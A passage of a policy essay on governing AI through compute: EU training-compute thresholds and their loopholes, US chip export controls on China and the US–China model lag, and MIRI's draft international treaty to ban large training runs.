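Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, makes a broader case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that small models increasingly outperform larger ones, that training compute doesn't capture data quality or other sources of capability, and that a fixed number soon becomes obsolete. She also objects that nobody has given a clear scientific reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the rules don't specify how to count FLOP in newer kinds of model.

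*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, answers these points. It accepts that small models will keep improving, but notes that the Commission can designate those individually. It agrees that regulators should explain their numbers and revise them as methods change. It also finds that estimates of training compute based on the number of weights and tokens are usually within a factor of two of those based on chips and running time. That is accurate enough for most models, though a model between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could fall on either side of the EU's threshold.

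Lennart Heim, who co-wrote that study, had argued with Leonie Koessler in 2024 that thresholds should serve only as a first filter. Crossing one should lead to a closer look at the model, and the results should determine what the developer has to do. Training compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. Outsiders can also check training compute without seeing the model, and only well-funded developers can use enough of it to cross a threshold.

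The filter argument is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold than for harmless models above it. A regulator can examine and clear the harmless ones, but a filter saves effort by leaving models below the threshold unexamined. Hooker's objection about small models is therefore the most serious, and the answer to it depends on whether the Commission looks for models below the threshold to designate. In the internal note that LexisNexis describes, the review of the threshold was among the priorities for 2026, but work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which the Commission would need for those designations, had lower priority.

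Developers also have legal ways to stay below a threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, 2025) describes four: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing one in a new model, expanding a small model into a larger one, and relying on unusually heavy inference. Distillation is another. In each case, some of the compute that produced the capability was used to train another model or is used after training ends.

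### Moving the number

Lowering a compute threshold to catch the capable models it misses also brings in more models that raise little concern. If software progress has cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the EU would have to lower its threshold to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to cover models as capable as those it covered in 2023. But Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, many of them old models trained with inefficient methods. A regulator that examined all of them would spend most of its time on models that raise little concern.

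Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they think society will adapt to older capabilities. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a compute figure, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 were above 10²⁶, so the change would have removed GPT-4 and most of the others from the list. However, the list would soon grow again, because the central forecast puts 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027.

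Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. In Epoch AI's central forecast, only about 11 notable models released in 2030 would exceed that threshold, compared with a total of 235 above a fixed 10²⁶. But Erben and colleagues warn that developers couldn't plan around a moving threshold, and that leading companies could shift it by choosing what to disclose. A company that announced an enormous training run would raise the threshold for everyone. The disagreement over GPT-4.5 suggests that the threshold would be hard to set from public information.

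### Counting more of the compute

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which leaves room for argument about what to include. If a developer trains a model entirely on answers written by another model of the same size, and keeps only one answer in ten, the total for a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP rises to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it includes generating the answers.

Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly updates the weights of the model the developer releases. They would exclude the compute used to generate general-purpose synthetic data, because developers can store the data and use it for many models, and often no one can reconstruct how much compute went into it. One public dataset contains answers from 17 models, many of them from companies that never disclosed their training compute. The practical case for this exclusion is strong, but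 it would give developers an incentive to move compute from training into data generation.

Including inference after release would be harder still. The February essay argues that the threshold would then depend on how people use a model, whereas present thresholds apply to the model itself. It suggests two thresholds, 10²⁶ FLOP for all models and perhaps 10²⁴ for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. Leading developers now train most of their models to reason, so the lower threshold would in practice apply to most of their models. Apertus would also exceed it if its developers trained it to reason.

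### Testing models or regulating companies

Capability tests are a more direct measure of what regulators care about than training compute. Ord notes that the EU could base its classification on them without a new law, but California couldn't under SB 53. Test results depend on how much reasoning the testers allow, so the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to take inference compute into account. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select, and that they test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This works for models that a company runs on its own servers, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can give it a larger budget than the developer tested.

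Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. Erben and colleagues note that a developer can deliberately train a model to do badly, and that testers may not know how to get the best out of it. A separate study for the Commission's research centre proposes counting a model's users, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. That would identify models whose faults could affect many people, but it would miss a dangerous model with few users. Neither test results nor user numbers are available to warn a regulator before training starts, so they can supplement a compute threshold more easily than replace it.

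A law could instead regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 for the Carnegie Endowment. A company large enough to be covered would have the same duties for everything it develops, including models it uses only internally and small models that reason at length. Ord thinks the secrecy of internal models is a reason to consider this approach. Regulating companies would also make most arguments about how to count FLOP irrelevant. But a small company with an unusually efficient method could train a dangerous model and have no duties under the law. A law could cover both cases by applying to any developer that is very large or whose models do well enough on dangerous-capability tests. It could also use a compute threshold to give early notice of big training runs.

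A government has to find developers who don't report, whichever rule it chooses. Cloud companies could help by identifying customers who rent very large clusters, but Erben and colleagues point out that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. The EU would need other governments' cooperation, or would have to rely on test scores and whistleblowers to detect models that took more compute than their developers admitted.

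## What have US chip controls on China shown?

Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models despite four years of US export controls, which restrict who can buy chips. The controls are the largest real-world test so far of whether software can make up for missing hardware. The results are hard to interpret because the US government changed the rules repeatedly, Chinese companies rented many of the chips they couldn't buy, and smugglers brought in others.

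### Four years of changing rules

US controls first targeted the machines that make chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) dates the current effort to 2018, when the US began urging the Netherlands to block sales of ASML's most advanced lithography machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Controls on AI chips followed in 2022. Nvidia then designed slower chips that complied with the rules, and Chinese companies legally imported about a million of them in 2024.

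The later history has gone back and forth, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* describe:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | The US extends the controls to some of Nvidia's slower chips |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
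| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it won't enforce that rule |
| December 2025 | The US approves sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China |
| November 2026 | The US restricts remote access to chips in third countries and withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Approving the H200 was a large concession. The chip has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, and the think tank IFP calculates that it exceeds the export limit on processing power almost tenfold. Exporters had to certify that sales to China wouldn't leave American customers short, but IFP points out that the government gave them no method for working this out. Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that in the short term the sales would help Chinese companies offset their shortage of compute for frontier training.

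The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 mainly concerns Chinese companies renting chips abroad. Before then, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions this way. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already provide Chinese customers with "significant" compute have 90 days to get a licence.

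The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s at one data centre or a group of linked ones. Running for a year at 40 percent of peak speed, that many H100s would supply almost 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than training Apertus took but less than a tenth of what the largest training runs used in 2025.

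Better software loosens this limit, unlike faster chips. If software efficiency triples each year, then two years from now 760 H100s could train a model that would take about 6,800 today, though American companies will have better software too.

### What DeepSeek did with 2,048 chips

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which are H100s with slower connections between chips. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

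By 27 January, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent that day, as investors worried that AI companies might need far fewer chips than expected.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* summarises an argument that some commentators made against export controls. If DeepSeek could match OpenAI's o1 with a fraction of the compute, they reasoned, then a company doesn't need huge numbers of cutting-edge chips to compete at the frontier, and controls based on the assumption that it does will fail.

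Others concluded that the controls were working. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After R1 came out, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid service. AI Frontiers presumes that the company lacked the chips to meet demand. By this reading, DeepSeek had enough compute to train one good model but not enough to serve everyone who wanted to use it.

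The episode is weak evidence for either side. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, so V3 shows what a company could do with chips that the original controls allowed. Its efficiency was also less surprising than news coverage suggested. V3 took about a sixth of the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. Software progress of threefold a year would have cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 to about a seventh over that time. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat that rate, but it was still within the range of published estimates of software progress.

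### How far behind are Chinese models?

Better evidence comes from comparing the two countries' compute with the quality of their models. Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, of the newsletter Exponential View, spent a week visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics laboratories. Huxiu published a Chinese translation of their essay in May, *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026). Every laboratory told them that a shortage of compute meant fewer experiments and smaller models. They estimate that the US had three times as much AI compute as China in 2023 and almost eight times as much at the start of 2026. Yet they put Chinese models only six to eight months behind US models.

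Other estimates from 2026 are similar. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio of US to Chinese compute at nine to one nationally, but at only about 3.5 to one between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart. The writer Dan Wang gives a sevenfold difference in compute and a lag of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports one tracker's estimate that the US has about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China 10 percent.

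Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute compared China's best models with published weights to the best closed models and found that the lag had shrunk since 2025.

| Source | US compute relative to China's | Lag of Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Azhar and Petrovic, May | 8 times | 6–8 months |
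| Parrack, October | 9 times | A few months |
| Freedom Frequency, November | 7 times | 6–9 months |
| EconoTimes, November | 7 times | – |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | – | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV | – | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |

These lags depend on the tests used. They also cover only released models, and American companies may hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do.

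### Is the lag shorter than it should be?

Azhar and Petrovic estimate that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies had as much compute for training as American laboratories had in mid-2023, because the companies use about half their compute to serve customers. If compute alone determined quality, Chinese models would have been at least two years behind. Azhar and Petrovic attribute the shorter actual lag to efficiency, and calculate that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

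That prediction assumes that training efficiency stays constant. In reality, a Chinese developer in 2026 can use 2026 methods, which the American developers of 2023 didn't have. The lag formula for two developers with equally good methods, ln(R)/ln(G), takes this into account. With training compute growing fourfold a year, it gives:

| US compute relative to China's (R) | Lag with no software progress | Lag at 3-fold progress a year | Lag at 10-fold progress a year |
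|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (leading laboratories) | 11 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 8 (whole countries) | 18 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 16 (if only China used half its compute to serve customers) | 24 months | 13 months | 9 months |

The last row is closest to Azhar and Petrovic's assumption, but it is too pessimistic about China because American companies also use a lot of compute to serve customers. With the national ratio of eight, an observed lag of six to eight months is a little shorter than the formula predicts at threefold software progress and about what it predicts at tenfold. To explain the observed lag, Chinese developers would have to be 1.5 to 2.3 times as efficient as American ones at threefold progress, but hardly more efficient at tenfold. Most of the four- to sevenfold gain could therefore be ordinary software progress that both countries share.

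The trend in the lag is harder to explain than its size. If the compute ratio rose from three to eight between 2023 and 2026, the lag should have grown from about five months to ten, assuming threefold software progress. Instead, it seems to have stayed about the same or shrunk. Either software progress has become faster, or something else has been helping Chinese developers more each year.

The ratio of national compute totals may also be the wrong one for predicting the lag. A country's total matters for how much AI it can run, but individual companies train the models, and China's compute is split among many companies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. ByteDance has much more compute than MiniMax or Z.ai. The predicted lag could therefore be a few months for the richest Chinese company and more than a year for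 a small one.

### What else closes the gap?

The formula also assumes that Chinese developers have methods as good as American ones. This needs explaining, because if the two countries had developed AI in isolation, a country with an eighth of the compute would probably have fallen further behind in methods as well.

Published research is part of the answer, and much of it is now Chinese. Azhar and Petrovic trace the spread of one technique, multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model keeps in memory as it reads a long text. DeepSeek introduced it in May 2024 and cut that memory use by more than 93 percent. Within about a year, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Ant Group were using it too. Most Chinese laboratories publish their methods and weights, with ByteDance the main exception, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them.

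Distillation lets developers imitate the behaviour of models whose methods are secret, which they can't do from papers alone. It could also explain why China's lag hasn't grown, because a stronger American model produces better outputs to train on.

Hidden compute may account for some of the difference too. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each drew as much power as an H100 in a large cluster, that would be about 1.2 million chips. The paper's public evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records sending to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records their first destination, and some of the servers contain no AI chips. But the servers' average price is so high that many almost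 certainly do.

A researcher quoted by EconoTimes estimates that Chinese-made chips, legally obtained foreign chips and smuggled chips each provide about a third of the AI compute inside China. The researcher calls the estimate uncertain and thinks smuggling peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Nanos and colleagues see signs of very valuable shipments in 2026. If smuggled chips make up a third, removing them would raise a sevenfold ratio to about tenfold. At threefold software progress, the predicted lag would grow by only two months.

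Smuggled and rented chips cannot explain a surprisingly short lag here, because this estimate of the compute ratio already includes them. Azhar and Petrovic count data centres in Malaysia and Singapore as part of China's supply, but no one outside the companies knows exactly how much they rent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that an American agency began to map this trade in August. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

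Chinese companies would have less compute even without the controls, because they have less money to spend on it. Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285 billion for American ones, according to Azhar and Petrovic. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Export controls therefore explain only part of the eightfold gap in compute.

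### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

Azhar and Petrovic think chip controls have pushed Chinese AI laboratories to become more efficient, and they compare them to Toyota after the Second World War. Steel was expensive and capital scarce, so Toyota developed a way of making cars that wasted little of either, and it eventually beat Detroit on cost and quality. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which they consider comparable in some respects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, costs an eleventh as much per input token and less than a twenty-fifth as much per output token. Z.ai reports a gross margin of 50 percent, which suggests that subsidies alone do not explain low Chinese prices.

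An article in Lawfare argues more broadly that the controls backfired, because the gap between US and Chinese AI had narrowed after three years of tightening restrictions. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different companies' models, Chinese models with published weights went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of traffic among the top models in 2026. The article suggests that denying China chips may have forced it to build cheaper and more open AI, which it gave away.

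Chinese developers have become good at saving compute, but it is hard to show that export controls are the reason. Start-ups with little money have to economise with or without controls. Chinese laboratories also compete fiercely and copy one another's improvements quickly. American companies are short of chips too, and both Microsoft and Anthropic have said that a lack of compute cost them revenue.

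The best statistical comparison of developers, by Mertens and colleagues, doesn't support the Toyota theory either. In it, DeepSeek got less out of its training compute than any other major developer. But the data end in March 2025, and the comparison covers training, whereas low prices mostly reflect the cost of running a model. A company short of chips may well put more effort into efficient inference, because every customer uses some of its compute.

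Even if chip scarcity produces better methods, it helps China catch up only if American companies can't use those methods. DeepSeek publishes most of its techniques, so American companies can adopt them and keep their lead. Small groups with a few unmonitored chips can adopt them too, so chip controls meant to preserve the American lead could make it harder to limit how many groups have a given capability.

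The effects on the use of AI are just as unclear. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that America's larger stock of chips would still give it an advantage in using AI across the economy. Chinese models didn't match American ones on Epoch AI's index. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese services handled about 9,000 trillion tokens in February 2026, more than twice as many as the main American and European providers. Official Chinese figures imply about half that number, which would make the two sides roughly equal. Small models use less compute per token than large ones, so a country with few chips can serve many people as long as they don't need the best models.

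### From a narrowing gap to a widening one

In the summer of 2026, the controls seemed to be failing. On 16 July, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Alibaba released a strong model within days. Some experts had put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, but it had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

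The estimate of a few weeks was probably too short. Moonshot's model lost to Fable 5 on most of those benchmarks, even though Moonshot chose them. But the release alarmed US officials. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic was already urging tighter export controls. Officials started to review offshore renting after Kimi K3 drew attention to it, and the November rule followed.

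By the end of November, the news had reversed. Tencent said that its next model would be late and that development would slow. According to EconoTimes, Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028 and said it would train its next model on Chinese chips. Z.ai's delay was already public. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for data centres there. Rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips fell in Asia, and data centres there began looking for American customers (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). Moving chips from Chinese tenants to American ones widens the compute gap between the two countries, because Chinese companies lose compute and American companies gain it.

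Forecasts also changed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the lead over them at three to six months, growing to nine. Even the Chinese state-run Global Times, in Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quoted the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang as saying the gap "could persist for quite some time".

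These are delays and predictions, and nobody has yet measured a wider gap. The rule had been in force for only about two weeks when the month ended, and a company that releases a model in early 2027 may have done most of the training before the rule took effect. It will also be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown, because the US restricted rented chips, pursued smuggling and supported defences against distillation at about the same time. The companies' announcements are still strong evidence that they can't easily replace lost chips with better software, because Tencent and Alibaba both expect to slow down despite having excellent engineers and full access to published research.

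### Can China make its own chips?

How long such a slowdown lasts depends heavily on Chinese chip production, which is growing from a low base. AI Frontiers reports that the US Commerce Secretary told Congress Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. For 2026, Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR, which Azhar and Petrovic consider roughly equal to Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Those planned shipments are about a tenth of the number of AI chips Nvidia shipped in 2025, and Nvidia's newer chips are much faster. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's best chip is five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17-fold by 2027.

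Chinese factories also have to keep up with frontier training runs, which use about four times as much compute each year. Based on Tao's figures, SMIC's total capacity rose by about 10 percent in the year to September 2026. However, that capacity covers every kind of chip, and SMIC could devote more of it to AI.

Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment have opposite effects on China's chip industry, so supporters and critics of the controls often talk past each other. When Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have more reason to buy Huawei's, and Huawei gains revenue and customers who help it improve its software. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued for selling to China for this reason. Controls on equipment limit how many chips Huawei can get made, however strong the demand. AI Frontiers argues that without them, SMIC would probably have bought its first top-end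 lithography machine in 2019 and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. If that is right, the controls as a whole have delayed Chinese self-reliance, even though the ban on chips has made Chinese companies want it more.

Chinese developers have moved part of their work to domestic hardware. DeepSeek worked with Huawei before releasing V4, and eight Chinese chipmakers' products could run the model on the day of its release, according to Eye on China. V4's training reportedly still used Nvidia's H800s alongside Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek relied mainly on Nvidia. Alibaba's next model will help show whether Chinese chips are good enough to train frontier models.

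### Rhodium's two futures

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates where American policy could lead. In one scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, the US strictly enforces its limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. Strict enforcement would double the compute gap in 2027, from 6-fold to 12-fold. By 2030, the results depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production:

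| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Doubling the compute gap adds a little over three months to the predicted lag at threefold software progress and just over two months at tenfold, whatever the gap was before. Strict enforcement would therefore lengthen the lag modestly, by about as much as the November forecasts expect. It would also halve the amount of AI that China can run relative to the US, which could matter more if governments use AI systems as workers, hackers or soldiers.

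A lead of a few months could become more valuable if AI begins to improve itself. Rhodium Group describes this as the central disagreement in Washington. Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls think the US has limited time to use its lead in compute, while Huang regards AI-assisted research as a normal step in the technology's development. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold advantage in compute might already let it do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival with equally capable models. If that persisted, the American lead in methods would also grow, and a lag formula that assumes equal methods would underestimate the lag.

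Rhodium's 2030 figures also show how much the benefit of strict enforcement depends on whether it speeds up China's self-reliance. If Chinese output grows at the same speed under either policy, strict enforcement always leaves a larger gap. But if Huang is right that strict enforcement is what makes Chinese output grow quickly, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as after a deal that left Chinese chipmakers weak. The US would have had a larger lead for a few years, but would have given up the revenue and influence that come from supplying China.

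Whether that happens depends more on lithography machines than on China's determination, since China is already trying to replace American chips and would probably continue after a deal. Rhodium Group expects the US government to follow neither policy consistently, because the government fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep changing. China would then keep building its own industry while the US only partly enforced its controls.

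## How long could an international ban on large training runs hold?

Unlike export controls, a ban on large training runs has to stop every developer in the world, including those in the countries that enforce it. The most detailed proposal for such a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and two colleagues at MIRI wrote it to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that is much better than humans at every cognitive task. They think ASI built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction, so they want a halt that could last for decades while researchers learn how to build it safely.

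### What the draft would prohibit

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit their code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to agree |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

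People could keep using any model that existed when the agreement began, however much compute its training took. New models would have to be trained with far less compute than today's best. Even Apertus took nearly seven times the compute limit to train. Officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train ASI, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the limits as a gamble. MIRI is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train ASI with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins, and that secret research afterwards won't make 10²² FLOP enough. MIRI expected an agreement to take effect in one or two years, and one has already passed. If software progress cut compute requirements tenfold each year, they would fall 100-fold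 in two years. A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when MIRI chose the limits would then need only the permitted 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement began.

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared work to check that nobody was training a banned model. If they couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

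The United States and China would run the system together. If either suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But both countries would have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues therefore expect each country to rely heavily on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who would get asylum abroad. Sanctions would usually be the first response to a serious violation, with cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres as a last resort.

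Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably enforce the 16-chip limit. The ban therefore needs training a dangerous model to take far more compute than a hidden cluster can provide.

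### Why limits on chips need limits on research

Software progress eats into that margin. As Barnett's list of 36 innovations showed, 16 H100s could supply the compute behind most published discoveries, so a limit on chips would leave much of the search for better algorithms untouched. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calculates what would follow if the leading developers paused while compute requirements kept halving every eight months. A developer with a tenth of their compute would match them in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity.)

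If software efficiency triples every year, 16 unmonitored chips could in 5.6 years train a model that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP. That is far short of the decades that Scher and colleagues want a halt to last. Software progress would have to average no more than about 23 percent a year for those chips to remain too weak for 30 years. A long halt therefore depends mostly on whether governments can slow research.

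The draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chips, how to manufacture them, and training across many sites. If officials prohibited a line of research outright, nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues also want officials to be able to restrict entirely different approaches to AI, because some might need so few chips that limits on computing would be useless.

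To enforce the rules, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors could also check the code of the training runs they approve for unfamiliar algorithms, which would suggest forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. That is few enough to track, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

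### Objections to the research limits

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but they think leaders would act if they understood the danger, perhaps starting with small steps such as sharing information. They estimate that a pause by the US alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the US and China would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

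Carlsmith thinks the incentives to hold back are better than people often assume. Suppose a country believes the risk of extinction is 50 percent if it builds ASI first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival races, the country has reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so the country may prefer to hold back as well. An agreement between two such countries could be stable, but not if one of them thought the danger was imaginary.

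Verification is a harder problem. The United States might be able to confirm that China isn't building new data centres, but it would be much less able to rule out a secret team working on algorithms. Carlsmith compares this to the Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme, which ran for years despite a treaty that banned it. If each government expects the other to cheat, each has a reason to start its own secret programme. Scher and colleagues reply that other countries would probably notice a large programme and that the law would deter most researchers, but they admit that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape detection.

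Such limits would also severely restrict academic freedom. Scher and colleagues call research bans "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend this one as necessary. They point out that since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person works for a private company. American courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine that planned to publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb. The US also controlled cryptography as a military technology until 1996. AI research resembles cryptography more than bomb design, because the knowledge is already widespread and people can use it on ordinary computers, so the failed attempt to restrict RSA encryption is a discouraging precedent.

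Carlsmith also worries about the surveillance that a research ban would require, and considers it much scarier than the surveillance needed to monitor chips. Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, since one to ten people might end up controlling the first ASI. That comparison persuades only people who already expect ASI soon.

### How governments could lose the option

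Governments that don't want a ban today might want one later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways they could lose the ability to impose one and rates how easily they could reverse each. The ratings are judgements, and Barnett isn't neutral about a plan he helped to write, but they help show which problems can wait.

| Reversibility | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI paradigms and heavier use of inference; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can operate autonomously |
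| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Governments can pass new laws or negotiate with a state that refuses inspectors, but they can't make people forget an efficient algorithm or be sure of recovering every copy of a model.

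The pathways also worsen one another. Untracked chips are more dangerous when algorithms improve, because the same hidden cluster can then train a better model. If states refuse inspections, research restrictions may fail, which allows algorithms to improve further. Eight of the other 14 pathways can lead directly to the outcome Barnett most wants to avoid, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model.

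Once such a model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train its successors. They would need to monitor clusters of only a few GPUs and distinguish dangerous work from harmless work on the same chips. Deleting the model wouldn't remove the need for these controls, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves earlier versions, and the developer could also have secretly kept a copy.

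Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop one that causes harm directly. AI that automates AI research would therefore qualify, even if it couldn't hurt anyone itself. It would also undermine research limits that depend on tracking human researchers. Current models may be approaching the ability to automate AI research, since METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI.

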